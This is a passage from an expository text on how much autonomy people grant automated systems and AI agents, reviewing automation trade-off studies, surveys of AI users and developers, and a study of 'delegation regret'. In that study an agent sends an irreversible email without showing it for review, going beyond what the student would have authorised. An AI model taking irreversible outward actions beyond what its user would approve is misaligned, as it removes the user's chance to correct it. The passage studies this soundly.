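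Researchers dispute how widely the pattern holds. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested it. The results may differ from those of laboratory studies because nuclear operators regularly train for emergencies, while most laboratory participants learn a task in about an hour. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, and training can protect people from some of the harm.

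Handing control back is harder at Level 3, where a driver who has been watching a film must take over within a reasonable time. Walker and colleagues report that many people argue such cars will still need to bring themselves to a safe state if the driver does not respond. Driverless taxis avoid this problem because they do not rely on the passenger to recover from a failure.

### Autonomy possessed, accepted and granted

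The autonomy a machine is capable of, the autonomy people say they would accept and the autonomy they grant can differ in either direction. A coding agent may be able to work alone for six hours, but its user may say she would accept one hour and then set it to ask before every command. Her employer may also forbid autonomy she would accept, or a default setting may allow more than she has considered.

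Surveys mostly measure what people say they accept. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*) asked each of 289 US adults who had used AI about nine tasks from everyday life and work. For each task, respondents said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They chose "a lot" or "the entire amount" in 41% of cases and "none" in 16%. They wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

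Respondents wanted an AI to take a leading role in a shared task only to a moderate degree (2.65 out of 5). They trusted an AI agent alone (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that execution, collaboration, leadership and authority are separate choices. One respondent wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". In the table's terms, the AI would pursue a goal alone most of the time but act after approval on major changes.

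There is less evidence about final authority because the survey had no rating scale for it. Wheeler and colleagues instead used an open question about how the AI should do the task. In 8.8% of the answers, respondents explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. The other respondents may have been willing to give up that right, or may have assumed they would keep it.

After allowing for other factors, respondents who trusted the agent one point more wanted about half a point more automation. This link looks much stronger than the average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use, but respondents rated both their trust and the automation they wanted in the same questionnaire about an imaginary agent. They had no deadline, no default setting and nothing to lose.

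*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI involved in their daily tasks, and placed their answers on a five-level scale of autonomy. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, developers accepted less AI autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome and more where the task was demanding. Those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk also accepted more autonomy.

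Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave the agents they already used. Developers most often gave agents high autonomy in testing (53% of developers) and least often in planning (34%). But some closely supervised agents even in testing, and others let agents plan independently. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for 2%.

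We can't conclude that the task hardly matters, because the remaining 70% includes both random error and cases in which one developer lets an agent work freely in testing but not in documentation, while a colleague does the opposite. The activities were also all parts of software development, so they differed less than booking a flight differs from seeking emotional support. Finally, the data are developers' own reports of what they do, which may be no more accurate than their reports of how carefully they read permission requests.

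Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted clearer limits on agents, or the ability to observe their work or undo their actions. This fits the argument that handing over control requires less trust when the hand-over is reversible. A developer who can restore yesterday's files may let an agent work all night without trusting it more.

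### Regret after delegating

People can also regret a hand-over that went well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each used it to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. The documents were invented and the agent used a test email account.

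| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

(Average ratings from 1 to 5.)

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which they define as regret that the agent went beyond what one would have authorised, even though it did the job competently.

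That student's complaint shows how hard it is to authorise something in advance. The student had approved sending an email, but not that particular email, which had not been written yet. Someone who gives a machine a goal, instead of approving each step, authorises a range of possible actions without seeing them, including some she would reject if she did.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and not simply because the stakes were high, since the submission check had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. However, the agent only identified the right file for submission, so the student could still check its answer before anything happened. In the table of four cases, the agent advised on the submission but acted on the email. The comparison shows that students minded an action more than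 advice, but it can't separate irreversibility from visibility, as the researchers concede.

Some of the lost trust may also be due to the quality of the email, which the students rated as the least successful of the five tasks. It is reasonable to trust an agent less with emails after it writes a mediocre one. A researcher could test how much of the regret concerns authorisation by having the agent write equally good emails for all the students, showing half of them a preview before sending, and comparing the two groups' regret afterwards.
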